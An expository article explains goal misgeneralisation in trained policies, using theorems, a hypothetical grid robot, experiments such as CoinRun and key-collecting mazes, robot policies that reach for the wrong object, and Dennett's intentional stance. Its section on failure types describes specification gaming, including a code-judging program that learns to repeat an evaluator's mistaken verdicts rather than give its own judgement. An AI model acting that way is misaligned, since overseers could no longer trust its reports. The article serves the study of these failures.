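# How trained policies come to look goal-directed in settings they were not trained on

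## What training fixes about a policy and what it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to act in ways that collect a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and robots, and chatbot developers use it in the later stages of training. When their surroundings change, the trained systems sometimes still avoid obstacles and take short cuts skilfully, but arrive somewhere their designers never intended, as if that had been their goal all along. This can happen because a system's score in training situations does not determine what it will do in other kinds of situations. Researchers disagree about what such an apparent goal is. Some treat it as a useful description of behaviour, some look for a mechanism inside the network, and others see a set of habits tied to situations.

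### Policies, rewards and the situations met in training

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It might take in the pixels of a video game and output a probability for each button. The reward is a number that the training program computes as the policy acts, for instance 10 for touching a coin and 0 for everything else. Training runs the policy many times, adds up the rewards from each run to get its return, and adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to high returns become more likely.

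Training uses a reward from outside the policy to adjust its parameters. Nothing in the procedure requires the finished policy to contain a representation of the reward, and many policies run after training with no reward signal. The reward also reflects only what the policy did in the situations it encountered, so it carries no information about states the policy never visited. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a policy can collect a lot of reward without being optimal in every possible state, since the agent may never visit some of them.

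The training distribution is the mix of situations in training, including how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a change in that mix between training and use, and a situation is "out of distribution" if training included none of its kind. Such shifts are hard to avoid because nobody can train a system on everything it will later encounter.

### Equal scores, different policies

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) states the problem in a general form. Each setting θ of the parameters defines a function, which is scored on how well it does on the training data. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well in training but give different outputs on later data. The score then gives no reason to choose one over the other. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and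 its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

Their smallest example has no neural network in it. A program books flights for a user called Alice. It rates each flight by a weighted sum of cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and it searches for weights that reproduce her past choices. There are two past choices. Once she took a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. The other time she took a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop day flight at 7. If *c*, *s* and *n* are the weights on cost, stops and night, her choices require only that

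*s* ≤ 3*c*, *s* ≤ *n* − *c* and *s* ≤ *n* + *c*.

Alice's real weights are (−1, −5, −3), meaning she dislikes paying, changing planes and flying at night. These weights meet the conditions, but so do (1, −5, 2), the weights of someone who enjoys high fares and night flights. A heavy enough penalty on stops is sufficient to explain both choices, so the other two weights can take either sign. A program that learns (1, −5, 2) makes no mistakes on the training data but books the flight that suits Alice worst in the test case.

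In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every distribution in training. They prove that if a training method can produce any policy that is optimal in such an environment, it can produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

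Training can leave open which of two goals a policy follows even when the goals do not tie exactly in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider an intended goal, which is the outcome the designers wanted and rewarded, and a proxy, which accompanies that outcome in training but may not elsewhere. They call a situation distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than *C* below the best return on the intended goal there. In every other training situation, whatever is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing situations in training and β their share in use, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let training stop anywhere within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that training would accept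 is optimal for the proxy in use and falls more than β*C* below the best average return on the intended goal. This is because a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 in each distinguishing training situation and nothing in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if one training situation in a hundred is distinguishing and ε is 0.01, training would accept that policy.

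Both theorems establish that an outcome is possible, but not how often it occurs. Friedl and colleagues assume a training method with no bias among equally good policies, but real methods are biased. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem mainly by this inductive bias. It expects training to favour a proxy that uses simpler features than the intended goal, or one that is denser, meaning roughly that it comes up more often along the way, as food does for the goal of having descendants. The type of network matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained image-processing agents to reach one coloured shape. When the agents chose between new objects, shape tended to matter more than colour, although the training objective did not constrain that choice.

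The role of chance is easier to measure, because an experimenter can repeat the training and change only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) did this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, with a hundred maze agents that learned to reach a yellow line. When the agents were offered a green line and a yellow gem, many went for the line and others for the gem, and most were still competent at reaching it.

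The same thing happens outside reinforcement learning. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times from identical starting parameters, on the same data. The percentage of words the model got wrong varied across the six runs by 0.04 points on new recordings similar to the training data, and by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The run that did best on the familiar kind of recording did worst on the different collection.

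### Three ways to fail

When a policy does badly in a new setting, the cause matters, and three kinds of failure need separate names.

In a capability failure the system does nothing coherent. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves through a simulated landscape and must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had an expert partner that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

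In goal misgeneralisation, the system keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The experimenters gave the same agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent expertly followed that partner past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. Its intact skill made the outcome worse than if it had stood still or wandered at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

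Specification gaming means scoring well on a reward that fails to capture what the designers wanted. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts as feedback. If the engineer regularly passes a certain kind of bug, the program scores best by passing it too. They prove that if an evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent ends up reproducing the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting its own best judgement. Correcting every verdict in training removes this fault in the reward, but it doesn't determine which goal the program learns, because "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" now earn the same reward. The two goals call for different answers when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch, and a program that follows the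 engineer in those cases has misgeneralised.

Behaviour alone may not show whether a policy learned the wrong goal from sound feedback or the feedback itself was faulty. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice in answer to a question about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the tuning included few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice, in which case the feedback was faulty. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided, which seems right without the ratings.

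The definitions are also imprecise in places. Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralising its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting and its behaviour fits a description that includes a goal better than one that does not. They define the second condition mathematically but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, they do not define how low the reward has to be. Shah and colleagues also require the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise its failure is one of capability.

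### A parcel robot

A hypothetical robot moves one cell at a time, never diagonally, on a 9-by-9 grid, where (1,5) means column 1, row 5. The robot starts at (1,5). A wall fills column 5 except for a gap at row 9. Beyond the wall, at (9,5), a parcel stand sits under a window. The robot receives a reward for reaching the stand and a small penalty for each move, so any route that takes the minimum of 16 moves is optimal. One such route goes three cells along row 5 to the wall, four cells beside the wall to row 9, five cells through the gap to column 9, and four cells back to row 5.

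Four quite different policies make exactly this trip:

- The **replayer** stores the 16 moves and repeats them in order, whatever is around it.
- The **wall-follower** steps towards the window's column, moves along the wall towards row 9 whenever the wall blocks it, and heads for the window's row once it has reached the right column. It looks one cell ahead and has no map.
- The **window planner** has an up-to-date map and works out a shortest path to the window.
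- The **stand planner** works out a shortest path to the stand with the same kind of map.

When there are several shortest paths, both planners take the one that crosses the columns earliest. All four policies earn the highest possible reward on the training floor. The first modified floor adds a second gap at (5,5), straight ahead of the robot. The second keeps that gap and also moves the stand to (9,1), but leaves the window where it was.

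| Policy | Training floor | Second gap open | Second gap open, stand at (9,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayer | 16 moves to the stand | 16 moves to the stand | 16 moves to the window |
| Wall-follower | 16 moves to the stand | 8 moves to the stand | 8 moves to the window |
| Window planner | 16 moves to the stand | 8 moves to the stand | 8 moves to the window |
| Stand planner | 16 moves to the stand | 8 moves to the stand | 12 moves to the stand |

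With the stand at (9,1), the window planner is an example of goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct throughout and the robot finds its way as well as ever, but it goes to the wrong place. The replayer shows a capability failure if somebody closes the old gap at row 9. It pushes against the wall five times, walks four cells back, and stops at (4,5), right in front of the new opening. For specification gaming, the engineers would have to make a mistake, such as mounting the delivery sensor on the window instead of the stand.

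In practice, training on one unchanging floor would favour something like the replayer. Langosco and colleagues list varied training among the preconditions of goal misgeneralisation, because without it the usual algorithms tend to memorise sequences of actions. The experiments on real agents therefore vary the layout widely and keep the proxy correlated with the reward.

Anyone who saw the robot go straight through an opening that wasn't there in training would be inclined to say it was trying to get somewhere. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes William James making the same observation about Romeo and iron filings. A card placed between the filings and a magnet stops the filings, but Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet: "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely." This flexibility makes behaviour look agentic. The replayer lacks it and turns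 away when it reaches the new gap.

The shortcut does not show which goal the robot pursues, though. While the stand remains under the window, three of the policies make the same eight moves to the same cell. Even after the stand has moved, the stand planner's path to (9,1) runs through (9,5), so an observer can't tell it from the other two until the ninth move. The stand's new position distinguishes the goals, but an experimenter would think of moving the stand only after suspecting that the window mattered.

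The short cut also does not show that anything was planned. The wall-follower doesn't compare routes, yet it makes the same moves as the window planner on the new floor. Another change to the floor would distinguish them, such as closing both gaps and opening one at (5,1). The window planner then goes round by row 1 and arrives in 16 moves, while the wall-follower walks to (4,9) and stays in the corner. A wall-follower that doubled back would arrive in 24 moves, so its longer route would still distinguish it from the planner. But a programmer could add one more rule, "if the gap is at row 1, turn the other way", and the two would match on this floor as well.

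## Agents that kept their skill and pursued something else

Real agents have failed in the same way as the hypothetical parcel robot's window planner. Langosco and colleagues produced the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a large neural network. They released them in 2021 under the name "objective robustness failure" and published them in 2022. Shah and colleagues added more cases the same year. Most of these experiments use small games. Any account of what an apparent goal is has to explain their results.

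### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game that generates a new level for every run. The agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the run. The coin is the only source of points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

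The agents sometimes collected the coin anyway, by bumping into it. To measure how often this happened by accident, the experimenters made the coin invisible. Agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, which suggests that it still attracted them to some extent. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Their agents also ran past the coin, but making it invisible hardly changed the reward, so they found no sign that the agents were still pursuing it.

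Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, an agent that ignored it would have lost at most 2% of the available reward. Under the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, training can settle on a proxy if the agent loses little enough reward by following it, but here losing 2% was usually enough to prevent this. Shah and colleagues made a milder change, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agents then collected it wherever it lay in the test.

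Both remedies depend on somebody noticing that the coin never moved. The original levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies. That variety taught the agents to cross new levels, but it didn't require them to look for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that goal misgeneralisation requires:

- Training must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new settings.
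- Some proxy must go together with the reward in training and come apart from it in the new setting.

CoinRun meets the first condition because its levels vary, and the second because the coin's position is fixed. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an agent trained under both may still learn the intended goal. They are also easy to meet, because almost every practical task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

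### Corners, colours and keys

In another of their games, the agent was a mouse that looked for cheese in a maze. In every training maze, the cheese was in the upper right corner. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the mouse ignored it and found its way to the corner.

They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. To their surprise, the mouse kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that going to the corner first and looking for the cheese from there adds few steps when the cheese is always nearby. But the same reasoning applies to CoinRun, where an agent could have run to the last fifth of the level and looked for the coin there, and the agents trained by Shah and colleagues still learned to collect coins anywhere. The games, training algorithms and networks all differed, so it's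 hard to say which of these explains the different results.

In a second maze experiment, the reward was at a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in each training maze, so the agent could not use position as a guide. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting trials in which it had to cross the line to get there.

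Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. Reaching the line and reaching the yellow thing had earned the same reward in training, and Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the designers wanted the agent to collect lines. The preference for colour is also less general than one might infer from the 89%, since many of the maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained went for the line.

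In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy was something the agent needed to earn the reward, unlike corners and colours, which only happened to accompany it. The agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. The test mazes contained twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

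The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which only delayed its reward. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach them, though it couldn't collect them.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that training favoured this goal because an agent comes across keys more often than it opens chests. Collecting keys earned no reward by itself, but an agent that concentrated on keys did well in the training mazes, so the proxy did not have to match the reward perfectly.

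### A misleading partner, dead monsters and felled trees

Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their examples. The system had to behave well in training and badly in the new setting, without further training in between. It had to keep skills that an observer could see. It also had to perform some non-trivial task almost perfectly in the new setting, so that one could reasonably attribute a goal to it.

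One example is the agent, described earlier, that followed a partner through coloured spheres in the wrong order despite the penalties. It was not built to show this failure. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through a run, so the agent learned to follow it and then remember the order. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position, but it was never rewarded for following.

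The misleading partner, which Shah and colleagues call an "anti-expert", was present throughout the test. In training, the partner had always been right, so the agent had never needed to stop following a partner when it was penalized. The agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns to be selective about whom it follows.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other examples were constructed deliberately. The examples therefore provide little evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice, but they do show that small changes can produce it.

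In Monster Gridworld, training and test differ only in the length of a run. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 board with apples, shields and five monsters that chase it. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it carries a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy therefore focuses on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

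Some agents trained on runs of 25 steps, with monsters almost always on the board. In test runs of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step runs. Agents trained on 100-step runs behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step runs, because they had already experienced a board without monsters.

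The failure was partial, as the agents from the short runs did collect some apples. It occurred even though their training contained evidence against the proxy, since they had earned points for apples and never for shields. That evidence made little difference to their score, because an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in 25 steps.

Tree Gridworld has no separate test. The agent keeps learning as it acts, and nobody resets the board, so its training consists of everything it has experienced so far. It earns 1 point for each tree it fells. The board holds at most ten trees, and with *n* trees standing, a new one appears at each step with probability

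max(10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log 11).

This probability is about 29% with nine trees left, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy cuts down fewer trees when trees are scarce.

At first the agent acted at random and rarely felled anything, so the board stayed full and any improvement in felling brought more reward. At that stage, the same improvement would serve both the goal of felling trees as fast as possible and the goal of felling them sustainably. Once the agent became good at felling, it cleared almost every board completely and earned close to nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In other experiments, the minimum probability of regrowth was zero, and the trees never came back.

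The agent reached a new situation through its own growing skill, not because an experimenter changed its surroundings. Its earlier experience had given it no reason to be careful. Because it was still learning, it could correct itself as long as there was some chance of a new tree appearing.

The remaining example uses only a prompt, with no reinforcement learning or parameter updates. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of a computer doing arithmetic for a user. Each expression had two unknowns, such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asked for both values before giving the answer. Given a new expression with one or three unknowns, Gopher asked for the values it needed. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied.

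The prompt also stated that the computer gives the value of an expression when it knows every variable's value. Gopher's behaviour fitted the examples better than it fitted this statement. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

They also apply the term to image classifiers. In one experiment they cite, every training photograph of a wolf had snow in it, and the classifier then labelled any picture with snow as a wolf. They interpret this as a goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, since skill and goal are hard to separate in systems that learn from labelled examples. Their caution seems justified for classifiers, which don't have to overcome obstacles to produce a label, so saying that the classifier detects snow explains the error just as well as saying that it has a goal.

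### Robots that pick up the wrong object

A robot can also learn a shortcut that leaves it unable to do anything useful. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an essay by an engineering student at the University of Toronto, describes six weeks of training a humanoid robot for a household-task competition. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It learned by predicting the commands in recorded demonstrations.

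The policy's inputs included the robot's joint positions and velocities, which usually made the next command easy to predict because a robot in motion mostly continues the same motion. The policy learned to rely on them, and its predictions were accurate even on recordings it had not trained on. But when it controlled the robot, the robot jittered in place and occasionally jerked, because the policy had learned to continue movements but not to start them. The developers fixed this by hiding the joint positions during part of the training, 60% of the time at first, so that the policy had to use the images.

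The essay calls this specification gaming, which is defensible because accurate prediction was a poor measure of what the developers wanted. The robot's behavior, however, was a capability failure. Continuing the current motion was a shortcut that worked in the recordings, but jittering in place achieves no outcome that could be called the robot's goal.

The same project produced behaviour that looked much more purposeful. After training on 22 tasks, the robot would back away from a failed grasp, reposition and try again, although no demonstration contained a retry. Yet the essay also describes the robot carrying a box to the garage and leaving without putting it down. These are one developer's observations, without counts, but they are a reason not to infer a lasting goal from a few seconds of persistence.

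Robots have also acted competently on the wrong object. The best evidence comes from *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested four policies that follow written instructions. Two were vision-language-action models, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, had also learned to predict future camera images.

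Robot training data often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can work out what to do from the scene without using the instruction. The experimenters kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk. The newly requested object was always visible and within reach. They tested all four policies in simulation and the first two also on real robots. The table gives percentages of trials.

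| Policy and setting | Went for the old object | Completed the old task | Went for the requested object | Completed the requested task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 86.5 | 69.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 96.5 | 90.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| FastWAM, simulation | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 96.3 | 84.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| π0.5, real robot | 80.8 | 74.2 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
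| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 94.2 | 90.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Language did affect the policies. When the experimenters replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9% in simulated trials of this kind, and from 98.0% to 11.7% in a set of tasks that differ in their goals. A simple classifier could also identify the requested object almost perfectly from the internal activity of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7, but this information rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

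Jiang and colleagues call this a "grounding gap" and do not use the term goal misgeneralisation, but the case comes close to the definition. The robots kept their skill at grasping and placing but used it on the object that belonged to the familiar scene. Shah and colleagues would also test whether the robots were capable of the requested task by seeing if a little extra training brought it out. Nobody ran that test here, but it would probably succeed in the simulated scenes, where the training data included all the objects and the required movement is much the same.

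It is less clear whether the robots were trying to reach the old object or repeating a movement they had learned for that scene. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that still made its usual grasp after the experimenters had removed the object. The policy also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. The replayer in the parcel example would behave the same way.

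One way to separate the two possibilities is to move a familiar object and see whether the arm follows it. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, did something close to this with a simulated arm and a small policy called SmolVLA. Five objects lay in five regions of a table, and the instruction named the object to grasp. During training, each object appeared in only three of the regions, so the policy had seen every object and every region but not every combination.

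On familiar combinations, the hand always ended within 5 centimetres of the right object, and the policy grasped it in 44% of trials. On new combinations, the hand ended within 5 centimetres of the right object in 2% of trials, and the policy never grasped it. The policy still grasped some object in 31% of trials, compared with 57% on familiar combinations. For this policy, at least, the instruction seems to have specified a set of places more than an object. The arm also lost some of its skill, so the result is partly a capability failure.

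In related tests, Emukpere and colleagues scattered the objects more widely. Success fell to 2% when the objects could be anywhere on the table, even after 100,000 demonstrations. In most of the failures they examined, the arm made smooth, confident-looking grasping movements towards places that seemed arbitrary. To attribute a goal to the arm, an observer would have to find something it reliably reached for, and smooth movement alone doesn't show that.

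*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that when an instruction named an unfamiliar object, the robot's policy often steered towards a more familiar one. In one trial, it approached a banana when it should have put a pink brush in a bowl. The evidence comes from videos that an AI model generated to predict the robot's behaviour, so it is weaker than evidence from the trials on real robots.

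### Other goals that fit the same behaviour

Most of these agents behaved in ways that fit more than one goal. The CoinRun agent, for example, may have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, and either goal would take it past the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested these two explanations by letting the agent pass through the wall, and the result favoured "move right". They accept that other goals may also fit the remaining experiments, and claim only to have found a plausible one for each.

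Some of the results could also come from an agent that has the intended goal but is wrong about what to expect. An agent that wants apples and expects more monsters would collect shields on an empty board. An agent that wants to open chests and expects keys to be scarce would pick up every key it passes. Either agent could behave on the test board exactly like one that wants shields or keys for their own sake. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change what the agent expects, for instance by giving it long experience of boards where monsters never return. But if the agent kept learning during this experience, its goal might change too.

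The definitions used by Shah's and Langosco's groups both concern only behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing a task well, whether or not the system represents that goal. Langosco and colleagues test their definition on a small grid by calculating whether a path looks more like one produced by a goal-seeker or by a fixed set of reactions. They say their work does not address mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network itself searches for actions that do well by some objective it has learned.

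None of these experiments looked for such a search inside the network. Jiang and colleagues examined their policies' internal activity, but they were looking for information about the requested object and the scene. A planner that valued keys would collect too many of them in the test mazes, but so would a network that had merely learned to move towards anything that looks like a key. The simpler network would also explain why the agent tried to reach the keys displayed at the top of the screen.

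## A goal as the best description of behaviour

One position in the philosophy of mind holds that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. On this view, the keys-and-chests agent has the goal of collecting keys if that description is the best available way to predict where it goes next, whatever its network computes. This would justify defining goal misgeneralisation by behaviour alone, even if researchers could read networks better.

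### Predicting a system by its aims

The position comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if the clock cannot work as designed, for example because it is full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given what it has had the chance to observe, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

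People who play against a chess computer take the third stance. They may know nothing about the program, but they can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook a few moves later as a result. Such predictions are usually incomplete. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimates that the stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves.

Dennett's bolder claim in the 1981 essay is that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably, over many cases, really has beliefs and desires, without having to meet any further condition. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but he thinks an observer can detect it only by adopting the strategy and confirm it only by the strategy's success. Whether a strategy succeeds is a matter of fact. Astrology, for example, might have predicted some people's behaviour, but as far as anyone knows it predicts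 nobody's.

The best argument for applying this view to trained policies is that goal descriptions still predict behaviour when circumstances change. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett compares an ordinary human observer with a Martian who predicts everything from physics. The Martian can chart every twist in what people do, but without the intentional stance it could not explain why the human's prediction, which takes far less calculation, comes true after all those twists. Talk of beliefs and desires picks out patterns in human affairs that survive disturbances.

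A second gap in the parcel robot's wall is a disturbance of this kind. An observer who had described the robot as heading for the window would have predicted the eight-move trip before anyone opened the gap, while one who had only written down the original sixteen moves would have predicted the wrong trip.

Describing a system by its goal requires no access to its parameters, and the same description can apply to systems whose internals have nothing in common. Someone deciding whether to use a system usually cares most about what it will do. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin misses the reward whether or not its network contains anything that deserves to be called a goal.

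Successful prediction alone is too generous a test for whether something has a goal. Dennett applies his intentional strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground. Lightning would therefore pass the test. A goal description should also have to do better than rival descriptions of the same behaviour.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes one such test, the "unity condition", which requires a goal to unite behaviours that would otherwise need separate explanations. For example, an animal seeks food in many different ways, triggered by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just that range of behaviour. A thermostat would presumably fail the test, since one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

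### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer treats a system as a device when describing it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent when describing it by the outcome it optimises. Any system can be described either way, so the question is which description is better. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the shape of its path. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

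AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a policy network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Saying that this network "wants to win at Go" is much shorter than writing it out as a rule, which would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Orseau and colleagues therefore think there is a strong case for describing the network as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board.

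To make the comparison, the observer draws up a list of possible devices *d* and a list of possible goals *u*. Each entry gets a weight *w*, and the weights in each list add up to 1. Every device and every goal implies some probability for a path τ, meaning the sequence of actions that the system took, given what it observed. The observer averages these probabilities over each list:

P(τ | device) = Σ *w*(*d*) P(τ | *d*)

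P(τ | agent) = Σ *w*(*u*) P(τ | *u*)

The two sums are called mixtures, and each gives the likelihood of the path under one kind of description. The probability under a device follows directly from its rule. For a goal, the observer first works out which actions are best for reaching it. The observer then assumes that the agent takes one of these with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over the values of ε, so a clumsy agent can still count as an agent. If the observer starts out thinking that the two kinds of description are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability after seeing the path:

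P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / [P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device)]

The experimenters tried this on a triangle they steered around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices were tables that determined the next move from the previous move and the kind of cell straight ahead. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon.

| Path of the triangle | Posterior for "agent" |
|---|---|
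| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

These results match what most people would say, but some of them depend on what the lists contained. "Avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the wall-following path could not count as pursuing that goal. The path that switched balloons counted as an agent's only because the experimenters had allowed agents to change their goal occasionally. Without that allowance, the device description fitted it better.

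The posterior of 0.92 for "device" in the random movement case is also easy to misread, because it compares two poor descriptions. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would have predicted the path slightly better than either mixture did.

Langosco and colleagues use this comparison in their definition of goal misgeneralisation. To count as still pursuing a goal, a failing policy must produce paths that are, on average, more likely under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The shortest paths to the goal's old position, rather than its new one, got a posterior probability of 0.9999 for "agent". Paths that began in unfamiliar places and moved at random, following a memorised route only if they happened to cross it, got 0.0674.

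The calculation separates goal misgeneralisation from capability failure when each appears in pure form. The experimenters generated the paths by rule, to imitate the behaviour of trained policies, so the check doesn't show how real networks would score. Langosco and colleagues also accept that drawing up a useful list of goals is hard, and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments.

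### The robot's eight moves

With the second gap open, the parcel robot goes straight along row 5 from (1,5) to (9,5) in eight moves. Of the floor's 81 cells, seven are wall and one is the start, which leaves 73 possible targets.

Suppose first that the observer considers only one device, which picks each of the four moves at random. The likelihood of the trip is then

(1/4)⁸ ≈ 0.000015.

For the agents, let all 73 targets have equal weight, and let an agent make a correct move with probability 0.9. The target at (9,5) alone gives a likelihood of

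0.9⁸ / 73 ≈ 0.0059.

With even prior odds, the posterior for "agent" is about 0.997.

That looks decisive, but random movement is a feeble rival. The tables of Orseau and colleagues include the rule "keep going while the cell ahead is empty", which would also produce eight moves in a straight line. Or suppose that the observer admits the device "step towards the window", which follows its rule with probability 0.9, and gives it 1% of the weight in the device list. The likelihood under the device mixture rises to

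0.01 × 0.9⁸ + 0.99 × (1/4)⁸ ≈ 0.0043,

and the posterior for "agent" falls to about 0.58. If the rule had 10% of the weight, the posterior would be about 0.12.

The robot made the same eight moves each time. The window rule predicts them exactly as well as the goal does, so the factor 0.9⁸ appears on both sides and nearly cancels out. This leaves a comparison between 1/73 and 1/100, the weights that the observer chose beforehand. A fuller calculation would include other targets that partly fit the moves, mostly the rest of column 9. Including them roughly doubles the agents' likelihood and raises the last two posteriors to about 0.73 and 0.21, but the conclusion still depends on which alternatives the observer considers.

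Observing more behaviour can settle this particular dispute. Suppose somebody closes both gaps and opens one at (5,1), and the robot takes the sixteen-move route through it. Four of those moves lead away from the window, and each has a probability of at most 0.05 under the window rule. Together with the first trip, this route raises the posterior from 0.58 to above 0.999.

The observer could admit a longer rule that also covers the new floor. One way to prevent endless extensions is to penalise length. In the most general version that Orseau and colleagues describe, the device list contains every possible computer program, and a program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a rule that needs a new clause for every floor eventually has less weight than a goal that needs none.

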